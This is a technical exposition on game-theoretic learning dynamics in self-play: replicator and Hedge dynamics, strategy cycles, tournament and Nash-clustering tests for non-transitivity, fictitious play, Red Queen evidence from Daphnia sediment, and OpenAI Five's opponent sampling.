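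Neural Replicator Dynamics has noisier updates than the policy gradient when the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. Rare actions appear in few samples, so the learner has to divide by the action's probability to estimate the average update correctly. In the policy gradient, this division cancels the factor π(a), but Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the division remains in Neural Replicator Dynamics. An action with a probability of 0.01 then produces an update about a hundred times larger, once in a hundred rounds. The average is still correct, but individual updates vary much more. The factor π(a) therefore reduces noise in the policy gradient, though it also makes the policy gradient slow to adapt.

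### Orbits in rock-paper-scissors

Take a population with shares of 0.5 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, or a self-play learner with those probabilities. Using the payoffs from the Background section, the replicator equation gives:

| | share | payoff | change in share per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.05 |
| **paper** | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.09 |
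| **scissors** | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | −0.04 |

The mean payoff is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0, as it must be in a symmetric zero-sum game. Paper's share grows and the other two shrink. Once paper is common, scissors grows, and then rock.

The product of the three shares starts at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03 and never changes, because a product's percentage growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and here that sum is zero. Each type's growth rate equals its payoff, since the mean payoff is zero, and the three payoffs always add up to zero. The population can never reach equilibrium, where each share is one third, because the product there is 1/27, or about 0.037. It also can't lose a type, because the product would then be zero. It moves around a closed curve on which each share varies between about 0.18 and 0.52.

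This balance depends on the game being exactly zero-sum. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the population spirals inward to the equilibrium if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, and outward if the reverse is true. In the outward case, nearly everyone eventually plays the same move, then nearly everyone plays the next one, and so on. The side-blotched lizards are an example of the inward case. Competitive games for AI agents are often exactly zero-sum, so the balanced case is common there.

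Species' shares of a population can keep changing even when feedback favors rare species. *Cycles in Zero-Sum Differential Games and Biological Diversity*, by Mai, Mihail and colleagues, models an environment that changes the payoffs to help whichever species is rare, but with a delay. From almost any starting point, the shares return arbitrarily close to their initial values infinitely often.

### Why the average settles

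The shares keep moving, but each one's average over time approaches one third. Over a complete orbit, rock's share returns to its starting value, so its growth rate averages zero. That growth rate equals rock's payoff, which is the share of scissors minus the share of paper, so scissors and paper are equally common on average. The same reasoning applies to the other moves, so all three averages are equal.

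The argument works for other games with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, provided that no share gets arbitrarily close to zero and each growth rate equals the payoff difference. Under the softmax policy gradient, the growth rates contain the extra factor π(a), so the strategies' time-averaged payoffs no longer have to be equal. Hennes and colleagues demonstrate this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where one of the winning moves earns 3 instead of 1. The time average of the replicator path converges to the equilibrium, but that of the policy gradient doesn't.

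Averaging also slows adaptation when the game changes, because the average still includes all earlier play. In *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) changed which pairing in rock-paper-scissors had the highest stakes every 3,000 steps, and the average policy adapted slowly. Play from the first 3,000 steps still makes up half of the average at step 6,000 and a tenth at step 30,000. Neural networks add another problem, since averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their policies.

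### Why finite steps spiral outward

Real learning and generations both proceed in steps. In a discrete version of the replicator equation for this game, each share is multiplied by 1 plus the step size times its payoff. With a step size of 1, the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.45, 0.39 and 0.16. Their product falls from 0.03 to 0.028, so the population has moved to a larger orbit.

This happens at every step because the three multipliers, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.8, average 1, and the product of positive numbers that average 1 is less than 1 unless they are all equal. Geometrically, each step follows a tangent to the curve and so ends outside it, as gradient steps did in the disc game. Smaller steps only slow the process down. Ten steps of size 0.1 reduce the product by about 0.7 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for one step of size 1.

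Garrido-Merchán ran Hedge for two learners in rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.1. They started near equilibrium, with the first playing rock 40 percent of the time. After 2,000 steps, the combined distance of their latest policies from equilibrium, measured by a standard statistical divergence, had grown from 0.036 to 1.2. Their average policies can still approach equilibrium if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

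With finite steps, learning can also behave differently from biological selection in games where the replicator equation converges. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* compares three processes that all approach this equation as the step size shrinks: reproduction in generations, imitation of better-paid individuals, and Hedge. The game it studies has two options, each of which pays less as more players choose it. Reproduction converges at any step size. Imitation can converge, become unstable or turn chaotic, depending on the payoffs and the step size. Hedge becomes unstable, and nearly always chaotic, once the step size is large enough.

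Reproduction and the Hedge learning rule differ in how far they can overshoot. Suppose the population is evenly split between two options with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2. Under reproduction, the better option's share can grow at most by the ratio of its payoff to the mean, 0.8/0.5, which takes it to 80 percent. Hedge multiplies the ratio of the two shares by e^(0.6δ), where δ is the step size. With δ = 10, more than 99 percent of players end up on the better option, which is then overcrowded.

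### When selection raises mean fitness

If each type's fitness is constant, the replicator equation implies that a population's mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, which can't be negative. Types with above-average fitness become more common, and the mean rises faster when the types differ more in fitness. Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" is often taken to mean that selection always raises mean fitness. If selection always did so, the mean would be a natural candidate for the fixed target of training.

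Yu, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic*, give the version for frequency-dependent fitness, which has a second term:

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness + average change in the types' own fitness

The second term exists because each type's fitness changes as the population around it changes. Its sign depends on the payoff matrix.

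In a symmetric payoff matrix, type i gets as much from meeting j as j gets from meeting i, so the players' interests coincide. The second term then equals the variance, and the mean payoff rises twice as fast as it would with constant fitness. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the basic equation of population genetics has this form, with gene variants as the players, because the two variants in an individual share its survival. Training agents to cooperate for a common reward has the same form. But the mean need not reach its highest possible value. If two players each get 2 when both choose A, 1 when both choose B and 0 otherwise, a population with less than a third A ends up entirely at B, with a mean of 1.

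In a symmetric zero-sum game, the second term equals minus the variance. In rock-paper-scissors with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the variance is 0.04. Selection shifts the population toward moves with higher payoffs, which alone would raise the mean by 0.04 per unit of time. But the moves' payoffs fall on average at the same rate, so the mean stays at zero.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the second term is negative and outweighs the first. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3x on average and defectors earn 1 + 4x. Defectors always earn 1 + x more, so their share grows until almost nobody cooperates. The mean payoff is 1 + 3x − x², which keeps falling from 3 towards 1 as x falls from 1 towards 0.

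When 90 percent cooperate, for instance, the mean payoff is 2.89. The variance term raises it by 0.32 per unit of time, but the loss of cooperators lowers it by 0.53 because everyone else earns less, so the mean falls by 0.21. In the Hawk-Dove game, the direction depends on the starting point. The population moves toward half Hawks, where the mean payoff is 0.5. The mean rises if nine in ten were Hawks at the start, but falls from 0.98 if only one in ten was.

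The same happens to a learner in self-play, with x as its probability of cooperating. Each update raises its score against a frozen copy of itself but lowers its score against its actual opponent, the updated copy. An algorithm that accounted for both copies changing together would maximize 1 + 3x − x² and learn to cooperate. Soma and colleagues describe a population of imitators as a single agent that maximizes the group's average payoff. This holds for the problems they mainly consider, such as bees choosing a nest site of fixed quality, but not for games like this one.

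### One network compared with many types

The match between population shares and action probabilities treats each action as a type. In nature, types are inherited, and which strategies survive depends on what offspring can inherit. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) shows that under the replicator equation, a strategy that is never a best reply can survive if individuals inherit only single fixed strategies. If they can also inherit mixtures, only strategies that a rational player could justify survive. A network is more like a single individual that carries a whole mixture. Its rare actions have no descendants of their own and survive only as outputs of the same weights that produce the common ones.

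Treating the whole network as the type gives a closer biological counterpart to self-play. In a model called adaptive dynamics, which Hofbauer and Sigmund describe, almost the entire population shares one strategy s, and occasionally a mutant appears with a slightly different strategy s′. If F(s′, s) is the mutant's payoff in a population of s, the population's strategy changes at the rate

ds/dt = ∂F(s′, s)/∂s′, evaluated at s′ = s

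This is the self-play gradient from the previous section, with the current population as the frozen opponent. Mutants that do better than the current population replace it, and the process repeats.

Adaptive dynamics also shows how self-play can miss a strategy that no other strategy beats. Suppose a mutant with strategy s′ scores 3s′s − s′² in a population playing s. If everyone plays s = 0, residents score zero and any mutant scores less, so mutants die out. But at s = 0.1, the slope of the mutant's score at s′ = s is 0.1, so the population moves away from zero. Self-play would stay at this equilibrium if it started there, but would not reach it from nearby.

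Mutation makes random changes and selection keeps those that help, while a gradient method calculates a direction of improvement. In a network with a million weights, a random change typically has only about a thousandth of its length along the gradient, so small random mutations would make progress much more slowly. But a gradient only gives information about strategies close to the current one, whereas a large mutation can occasionally produce something quite different. Some learning rules do include a term that resembles mutation. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a form of Q-learning (which learns the value of each action) with random exploration follows the replicator equation plus a term that pushes all probabilities toward equality. This term keeps known actions from disappearing but doesn't create new ones.

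### When strategies share parameters

In the replicator equation, the ratio between two types' shares depends only on the difference between their payoffs. It makes no difference whether the types are similar. In a neural network, the same weights affect many logits, so a change that raises one logit usually moves others as well. For a small step of Neural Replicator Dynamics, the change in an action's logit is

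Δy(a) ≈ η Σ_b K(a, b)[q(b) − v]

where K(a, b) measures how much the logits of a and b depend on the same weights. If each action has its own parameters, K is 1 for an action with itself and 0 for any other pair, and the replicator equation returns.

Now suppose that rock and paper share most of their weights, so that K between them is 0.8, while scissors remains separate. At shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the payoffs are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Per unit of step size, rock's logit changes by −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.14, paper's by 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, and scissors' by −0.2. The share-weighted average change is about 0.10. Rock's logit rises by more than that, so rock becomes more common even though its payoff is below average, whereas its share would fall under the replicator equation.

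Situations are coupled in the same way. A network that plays poker uses the same weights for every hand, so learning to bluff with one hand can change how it plays another. The proof that Neural Replicator Dynamics is equivalent to Hedge therefore applies to tables with a separate entry for each action, not to networks in general.

Organisms have related constraints because one gene can affect several traits. Adaptive dynamics can represent how these constraints make evolution easier in some directions than in others, using a matrix with the same mathematical role as K. But a network's K depends on its architecture and current weights, so training changes which strategies move together.

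## How strategy cycles are detected and how common they are

To check whether a training run is cycling through strategies, researchers save copies of the policy at regular intervals and later play all the copies against one another. They look for the pattern seen in the disc game, where every agent beat its predecessor, but by the seventh step the newest agent lost to the first.

### Tournaments between saved versions

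The results form a payoff matrix, with the saved versions listed by age along both sides. If training only ever made the agent stronger, every version would beat all earlier ones. This approach, which treats whole policies as moves in a smaller game, is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of its use, from auctions to cyber-security.

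In a cycle of three versions, version 2 beats version 1, version 3 beats version 2, and version 1 beats version 3. A loss to an earlier version is not enough to show a cycle. If version 3 loses to versions 1 and 2, it may just be worse than both, and the three still have a consistent ranking.

Luck can also produce loops. Two equal players who meet 30 times will finish 18 to 12 or further apart about 36 percent of the time, but over 200 games a split that wide (60 to 40 percent) happens less than 1 percent of the time. If coin tosses decided every match, a quarter of all trios would form a loop on average. In the supplementary information for *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, Deng, Xu and colleagues count 177 three-way loops among 19 rock-paper-scissors programs. Those programs form 969 trios, so coin tosses would produce about 242 loops, and we can't tell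 from the count alone whether the loops are real cycles or luck. The same caution applies to *Who is a Better Player* (2025), which reports 93 loops among 20 language-model players in the board game Gomoku and 8 in chess, with each pair meeting only once per tournament.

Ding (2026) ran a test with more games per pair in *ShuttleArena*, training an agent to play simulated badminton, mostly against its own past versions. Ding saved 30 versions, one every 200,000 steps, and evaluated each pairing over 200 rallies. Later versions usually won, but some clusters of pairings did not follow this pattern, which Ding interprets as possible non-transitivity.

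### Why a single rating hides loops

Ratings rank agents in a single order, which cannot represent a cycle. The ratings that a cycle produces depend on which matches are used to calculate them. In the disc game, rating each version only by its matches against its predecessor would put the twelfth version far above the starting agent, although the two are identical. Fitting the ratings to a full tournament among versions spaced evenly around the circle would give them all the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even result in every match.

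An agent's rating depends partly on how common each of its opponents is. In rock, paper and scissors, for example, adding a second copy of scissors makes rock the top-rated strategy. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by taking ten saved policies from independent training runs, computing the Nash equilibrium of their payoff matrix, and using that mixture as the standard opponent. Adding a duplicate doesn't change the result of this test, because the two copies of scissors share the one-third weight that a single copy would have.

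Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, found a loop of this kind in the published results of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo combined a policy network that proposes moves, a value network that estimates who is winning, and fast simulated games. Its developers also tested variants that lacked some of these parts. The seven AlphaGo variants ranked consistently against one another. The full program beat the variant without a value network in 95 percent of games and the one without simulated games in 99 percent. But when Tuyls and colleagues added Zen, an older commercial program, they found a loop in which the variant with only a value network beat the one with only a policy network, which beat Zen, which beat the variant with only a value network.

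The loop shows that a set of related agents can look transitive until an unrelated one joins. It doesn't show that AlphaGo's training cycled, because the variants were different designs rather than successive saves from one training run. The win rates are also uncertain. For one trio of AlphaGo variants, with 63, 65 and 133 games per pair, Tuyls and colleagues could guarantee only 78 percent confidence that all three estimated win rates were within 15 percentage points of the true values. By the same formula, 95 percent confidence that they were within 5 points would require about 950 games per pair.

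### Cycles in common self-play algorithms

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues ran the tournament test on five ways of choosing training opponents in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2022). One game was ten-round rock-paper-scissors, in which the agent remembers the last three rounds and the higher total score wins. The other was Connect Four, which is much more transitive. They saved 100 versions of each agent in the first game and 60 in the second, and played 30 games per pair.

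| training opponents | repeated rock-paper-scissors | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| **current version only** | beats the previous version, but alternates between winning and losing against older ones | slow progress, with an average win rate of 53% against earlier versions |
| **past versions, mostly recent** | similar cycling | similarly slow progress |
| **later half of past versions** | beats that half, but loses to versions just before it | same pattern |
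| **all past versions equally** | beats most earlier versions | beats most earlier versions |
| **equilibrium mixture of past versions** | improves overall, but versions after the 37th lose to versions 20 to 26 | improves, with the last version usually the most heavily weighted at equilibrium |

When an agent trained against only the later half of its past versions, version 40 would practise against versions 20 to 39. It would tend to beat those but lose to the ones just before version 20, because training no longer rewarded it for beating them. Hernandez and colleagues had not expected this in Connect Four, which they thought was transitive and so should not need a large pool of opponents. They suggest that Connect Four has a cyclic part after all, or that the neural network introduces cycles, since changing its weights to beat one opponent can worsen its play against another.

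Each of these matrices comes from one representative run. Individual entries are noisy because each pair played only 30 games, so the broad bands of wins and losses are better evidence.

A tidy matrix also doesn't guarantee the best players. When Hernandez and colleagues compared whole populations of saved versions in repeated rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play cycled but still did better than the two methods in the last rows of the table. They suggest that it quickly passed through rock, paper and scissors, which together are enough to build an equilibrium mixture even if no single version is hard to beat. In Connect Four, training against the equilibrium mixture produced the strongest population, although training against all past versions equally gave the cleaner matrix.

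Researchers can also look for cycling by measuring exploitability, or how often a freshly trained opponent beats a frozen policy. *GARIP* (2026) uses this measure to compare plain self-play with a method that ties the policy to a running average of its past. Across four games, the running average helped where plain self-play cycled. In a game without cycling, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, with the trained opponent winning only 25 percent of the time.

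### Nash clustering and the spinning top

Whole games are harder to survey than single training runs, because even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct deterministic strategies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, takes a large sample of strategies and sorts them by a method called Nash clustering:

1. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix. If there are several, choose the one that spreads its probability most evenly.
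2. Put every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the top cluster.
3. Remove those strategies and repeat with the rest until none remain.

If the available strategies are a champion who beats everyone, the three moves of rock-paper-scissors, and a player who always resigns, the equilibrium is to play the champion every time, so the champion alone forms the top cluster. Rock, paper and scissors form the next cluster, and the resigning player forms the last. A cluster's position measures skill, and its size measures non-transitivity at that level. If both sides choose their best mixtures, a higher cluster never loses to a lower one on average. A single member of a higher cluster can still lose to a member of a lower one. For example, a strategy that narrowly beats rock but loses heavily to paper and scissors belongs in a lower cluster than rock.

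The nine games were Go and Quoridor (a game of racing and building walls), each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Hex on a 3×3 board, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe where completing a line loses, and StarCraft II. In all nine, the clusters were largest at middling skill and small among the strongest and weakest strategies, so a plot with skill on the vertical axis is shaped like a spinning top. Some cycles remained near the top of the skill range, for instance in 3×3 Go.

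Games that theorists designed for study often look different. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins. Its clusters kept growing with skill, because a strong player must randomize among more and more arrangements. Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle among the divisions that people most often chose in a Facebook version with 100 troops and five battlefields. If each player assigns the numbers to battlefields at random, 20-20-20-20-20 always beats 10-10-35-35-10, 10-10-35-35-10 beats 1-32-33-1-33 nine times in ten, and 1-32-33-1-33 always beats 20-20-20-20-20.

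### How many opponents a learner needs

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if the training population contains a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. A learner can beat a population of only rock by switching to paper, without gaining skill, but only a stronger kind of player can beat rock, paper and scissors all at once. Because clusters are largest at middling skill, a learner should need the most varied opponents there and fewer as it approaches the top. Starting from imitation of skilled humans may let it skip the largest clusters.

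They tested this idea on the sampled strategies. They started with a population of the weakest ones and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size, which varied by game, reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough to avoid cycling in a game that follows Elo ratings exactly, but no population size prevented it in the disc game.

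Unlike the experiment, the theorem requires the new strategy to beat every member, not only the average. Neither gives a practical method, because measuring the widest level of a large game requires searching the whole game.

### Limits of the spinning-top result

The shape depends on which strategies the researchers sampled. For each of the eight board games, they generated 2,000 agents using standard search algorithms with different search depths and random seeds. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 agents per game on average. The original 2,000 included 900 agents set up to lose. The researchers included them to reveal the narrow bottom of the spinning top, but few real training runs would produce such agents.

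A simple random model in the same paper suggests another reason for caution. Each strategy has a skill drawn from a bell curve, and the score between two strategies is their difference in skill plus random noise. This model also produces a spinning top, even though the noise is equally strong at every level of skill. Most strategies have middling skill, so strategies at that level have the most near-equals with which to form a loop. Some of the bulge in the real games could likewise reflect how many strategies the sample contained at each level.

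Cluster size can also overstate cycling. Perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw against each other, so they are all in the top cluster even though none of them beats another.

The StarCraft II data, which come from 900 agents in AlphaStar's league, have a different problem. The early agents lose to almost everyone partly because later agents trained to beat them, so the narrow bottom partly reflects the league's history. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the data describe AlphaStar's agents more than the game. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) similarly found that in Go, the AlphaGo variants had a simple transitive structure but a more representative sample of policies did not.

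The spinning-top paper also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, the two players fill the 19×19 board except for its center point, and each encodes an identification number in the order they place their 180 stones. Black then looks up in a table who is supposed to win, and either resigns or plays the center stone and wins. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a very long cycle. The same argument gives 47 strategies with any desired pattern of results in tic-tac-toe. It doesn't show that a learner trying to win would ever encounter such a cycle.

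Evidence from human play suggests that cycles matter little among strong players of some popular games. Bertrand and colleagues analyzed 4.7 million online chess games between highly rated players and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. They split the payoff matrices into components called disc games and checked whether the largest one was transitive or cyclic. In chess, it was fully transitive once they kept only pairs of players who had played each other more than 80 times. StarCraft II was also mainly transitive, but less so than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair. Both games could still have smaller cyclic components. The StarCraft II analysis also pooled each player's results across the game's three factions, which could hide cycles between factions.

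### Water fleas from pond sediment

Biologists can also test past generations against present ones if the old generations survive in a form that they can revive. Some eggs of the water flea *Daphnia* stay dormant for decades in pond mud. *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution* describes how researchers can slice a core of this sediment into layers, date the layers with radioisotopes and hatch the eggs. Spores of the bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa* survive in the same mud.

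Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, took two cores from a shallow pond in Belgium. They cut them into slices 2 centimeters thick, each covering two to four years, with the oldest dating back up to 39 years. They then exposed water fleas from each slice to parasites from the slice below, the same slice and the slice above:

| parasites | average share of hosts infected |
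|---|---|
| **from the past (slice below)** | 55% |
| **from the same time** | 65% |
| **from the future (slice above)** | 57% |

Parasites from the same time as the water fleas did better at infecting them than past parasites in 10 of 13 comparisons, and better than future ones in 11. The future parasites had lost some of their ability to infect the older hosts, presumably while adapting to newer ones. If the parasites had simply become better at infecting water fleas over time, the future ones would have done best.

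These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. The overall effect of timing was borderline significant (p = 0.05). It was clear in the experiment on the first core, which used three parasite samples per slice, but not in the experiment on the second, which used only one. The design also compared only neighboring slices, so it could detect parasites losing old adaptations but not regaining them later, which a full cycle would require.

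Decaestecker and colleagues also simulated a system in which each parasite type infects only the host type that matches it. Common hosts suffer most, which is negative frequency-dependent selection, and infectivity rises and falls in cycles. In the simulation, parasites from slightly later than the hosts did best because they had had time to adapt to them. When the results were averaged over 11 generations, parasites from the same time as the hosts did best, as in the pond, where a slice contains perhaps 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. Averaging over more generations weakened the pattern. The spacing of saved policies can hide a cycle in a similar way. Someone who saved the disc-game agent only every twelve steps would save the same agent each time and see no cycle.

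Over the whole period, the parasites became neither better nor worse at infecting hosts of their own time, much as an agent in self-play keeps winning half its games against itself. But later parasites produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more. Some traits therefore changed steadily while the parasite's ability to infect particular hosts rose and fell.

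## Training against past versions and mixtures of opponents

Saved versions of an agent can serve as training opponents as well as tests. A new strategy that beats only the latest version scores poorly because it also has to play the older ones. In 1949, George Brown proposed a method of this kind for solving games by computer, which became known as fictitious play.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, a player learns a best response to the mixture of all opponents seen so far. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, describes the two-player version, in which both players repeat three steps:

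1. Count how often the opponent has played each move so far.
2. Treat those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy.
3. Play the move that scores highest against it.

A player's average after t + 1 rounds is t/(t + 1) times the old average plus 1/(t + 1) times the new move. The new move therefore makes up half of the average in the second round and 1 percent in the hundredth.

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both open with rock and repeat their last move whenever two moves are equally good. They then always make the same choice as each other, in runs that get longer:

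| rounds so far | latest run | average rock, paper, scissors | exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 papers | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6 scissors | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.3 |
| 19 | 9 rocks | 0.53, 0.16, 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 12 papers | 0.32, 0.48, 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 46 | 15 scissors | 0.22, 0.33, 0.46 | 0.13 |

The players never stop cycling, and the move each is repeating at any moment has an exploitability of 1, so only each player's average becomes less exploitable. From the third run on, each run is three rounds longer than the one before, but the total number of rounds grows faster, so each run shifts the average less.

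### Why the average converges in zero-sum games

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. A lemma from Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, shows the main reason. Let a be the most that one player could earn against the other's average, and b the most that the other could earn in return. In a zero-sum game, a + b is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Each player now adds a best response to their own average, with weight η = 1/(t + 1). As long as both moves remain best responses,

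new (a + b) = (1 − η)(a + b) + η(A + B)

where A and B are the payoffs that the two added moves earn against each other. In a zero-sum game A + B is zero, so a + b shrinks by the factor 1 − η.

If the best responses never changed, a + b would fall in proportion to 1/t. But they do change, and a player who acts in discrete rounds responds to each change slightly late, which slows the fall. In the table, the exploitability multiplied by the number of rounds rises by 1 with each new run. These increases make the exploitability in rock-paper-scissors fall only in proportion to 1/√t, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

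In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at this rate in all zero-sum games. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten moves per player in which the rate is no better than t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed games with a rate of t^(−1/k) for every whole number k of 2 or more. For k = 4, the game has 20 moves per player, and a tenfold improvement requires 10,000 times as many rounds.

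Players can avoid this problem by using the Hedge rule instead of always playing the best response. Roughgarden explains that their average strategies come within ε of equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to log(n + m)/ε², where n and m are the numbers of moves available to the two players.

### Shapley's game

The argument above works only when A + B is zero. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a family of non-zero-sum games in which fictitious play can cycle forever. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) analyzes one that is close to rock-paper-scissors, except that a win scores 2, a loss scores 1 and a draw scores 0 for both players. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each move with probability one third, which gives each an average score of 1.

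Suppose one player has settled on paper and the other on rock. The player with rock eventually switches to scissors, which beats paper. The player with paper then switches to rock, and so on through six pairings, none of which is a draw:

paper–rock, paper–scissors, rock–scissors, rock–paper, scissors–paper, scissors–rock

The payoffs in each of these pairings add up to 3, so by the formula above, a + b moves toward 3, and late switches can only raise it. At equilibrium a + b would be 2, so the averages can't reach equilibrium.

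The runs also grow exponentially, so each one makes up a substantial part of all play so far and shifts the average. Ganzfried found that one player's frequencies were 0.31, 0.60 and 0.09 after 100,000 rounds, and 0.39, 0.06 and 0.55 after a million. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove that such cycles are stable under both fictitious play and the replicator equation.

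Some starting points don't lead to the cycle. When Ganzfried started the players with random mixed strategies, about a third of 100,000 runs came very close to equilibrium. The formula implies that the players in such runs must draw at least a third of the time, because the average total payoff has to fall from 3 to 2.

A long memory of past play doesn't always help. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, give examples where players benefit from making compatible choices but fictitious play never leads them to do so. Learning rules that gradually forget the past and include small random deviations do succeed. The case for training against old versions is therefore strongest in two-player zero-sum games.

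### OpenAI Five and its reward

Training a neural network against a mixture of its past versions doesn't require computing an average network. If the network plays a randomly drawn past version in each game, its expected score equals its score against the whole mixture.

OpenAI used a partial form of this method to train OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes compete to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that five copies of one network with 159 million parameters controlled the heroes, and that a typical game lasted about 20,000 time steps.

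With only a single reward at the end, it would be hard to tell which of those steps had helped. The researchers therefore used a shaped reward, which also counts events during the game that players consider good or bad. Every hero on the winning team received 5 points, a hero that died lost 1 point, and each unit of gold was worth 0.006 points. A "team spirit" setting, which rose during training, controlled how much teammates shared their rewards.

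The system made this reward zero-sum by subtracting the five enemies' average reward from each hero's. A hero that dies, for example, loses 1 point, and each enemy gains 0.2. Without the subtraction, both teams could have raised their rewards together, perhaps by collecting gold and leaving each other alone.

The shaped reward still differs from winning, since a team can collect a lot of gold and lose. In a smaller experiment that rewarded only wins and losses, the network learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it learned much more slowly.

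### How OpenAI Five chose its opponents

Berner and colleagues had the latest network play against itself in 80 percent of training games and against a past version in the other 20 percent. They included past versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

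They did not choose past versions uniformly, as fictitious play would. Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system picked it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). Every ten training iterations, the current network joined the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If a past version won its game, its score stayed the same. If it lost, the score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η/(N pᵢ)

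Here N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. With 100 equally likely versions, N pᵢ is 1, so a loss lowers a version's score by 0.01 and its chance of selection by about 1 percent. If a version's chance of selection is a tenth of the average, a loss lowers its score by 0.1.

Dividing by pᵢ makes up for the fact that unlikely versions play fewer games. If the current network beats version i with probability wᵢ, then each game against the pool lowers that version's score on average by

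pᵢ × wᵢ × η/(N pᵢ) = ηwᵢ/N

The selection probability cancels, so the average fall in a version's score depends only on how often it loses. For small steps, this is the replicator equation written for logits. A past version's share of the pool grows if it beats the current network more often than the pool does on average, and shrinks if it does so less often. The pool is a population under selection, although its members never change. Scores never rise, so an old version regains share only when the others' scores fall faster.

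The spread of these probabilities partly reflects how fast the network is improving. A network that improves quickly beats old versions nearly every time, so only recent ones keep high scores. When improvement slows, older versions still win some games, and the probabilities are spread over more versions. Berner and colleagues found that the pool came to include many more past versions as training went on, and took this as a sign that progress had slowed after a warm-up period. Cycling could produce the same pattern, because old versions would also keep their scores if the network returned to strategies they beat.

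### Ten months of training in a changing game

OpenAI Five trained for about 180 days between June 30, 2018 and April 22, 2019. On April 13, 2019, it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days so that players could look for weaknesses. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0 percent.

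The public games tested exploitability better than the match against OG did, because thousands of teams could try unusual strategies. Some of the 29 teams won more than once, so a few may have found repeatable strategies. But four days of human attempts give only a lower bound on what a determined opponent could achieve.

The game also changed during training. Dota 2's developer released new versions, and OpenAI gradually gave the network more items, observations and actions. OpenAI also doubled the size of the network's main layer. It made over twenty such changes using a method it called surgery, which converted the old network into one that fitted the new setup and played about equally well. The last change of game version came eight days before the match against OG. The network therefore trained on a series of related games. A rating curve over the ten months favors later networks, because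 they had trained on versions closer to the one used for rating.

When OpenAI let the network decide when to pay to revive a dead hero, the network at first used this action badly. Its teammates and opponents were copies of the same network, so it began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused the action. The researchers avoided this by introducing new features in a small share of games and slowly increasing that share.

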